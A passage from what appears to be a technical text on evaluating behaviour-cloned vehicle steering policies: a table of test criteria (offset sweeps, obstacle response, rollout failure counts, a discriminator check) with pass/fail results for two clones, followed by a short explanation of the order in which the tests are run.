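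| Sweep from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 | Correct side and at least 90% of full rate at all offsets beyond 0.005 | Fails, weaker than 90% up to 0.045 | Fails, 70% everywhere |
| Obstacle appears at x = 0.06 while the vehicle drives straight | At least 90% of full rate within one step | Passes | Fails, 70% |
| 41 rollouts from −0.02 to 0.02 | No failure except at x = 0 | Fails, 17 failures | Passes |
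| Final offset in the same rollouts, leaving out x = 0 | Within 0.02 of the demonstrator's | Fails | Fails, 0.045 short |
| 3,000 rollouts from random starts | No failures, which puts the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence | Fails, about 24 expected | Passes |
| Discriminator on new runs, within 0.05 of zero | Upper confidence limit on accuracy below 60% | Fails, 100% | Fails, 100% |

The sweep is a good first test because it requires no driving and both clones fail it. The random rollouts come last because there is no need to run 3,000 of them on a policy that fails the 41 chosen rollouts. A developer who cares only about safety could keep just the two criteria on failed rollouts, and would then accept the gentle clone.
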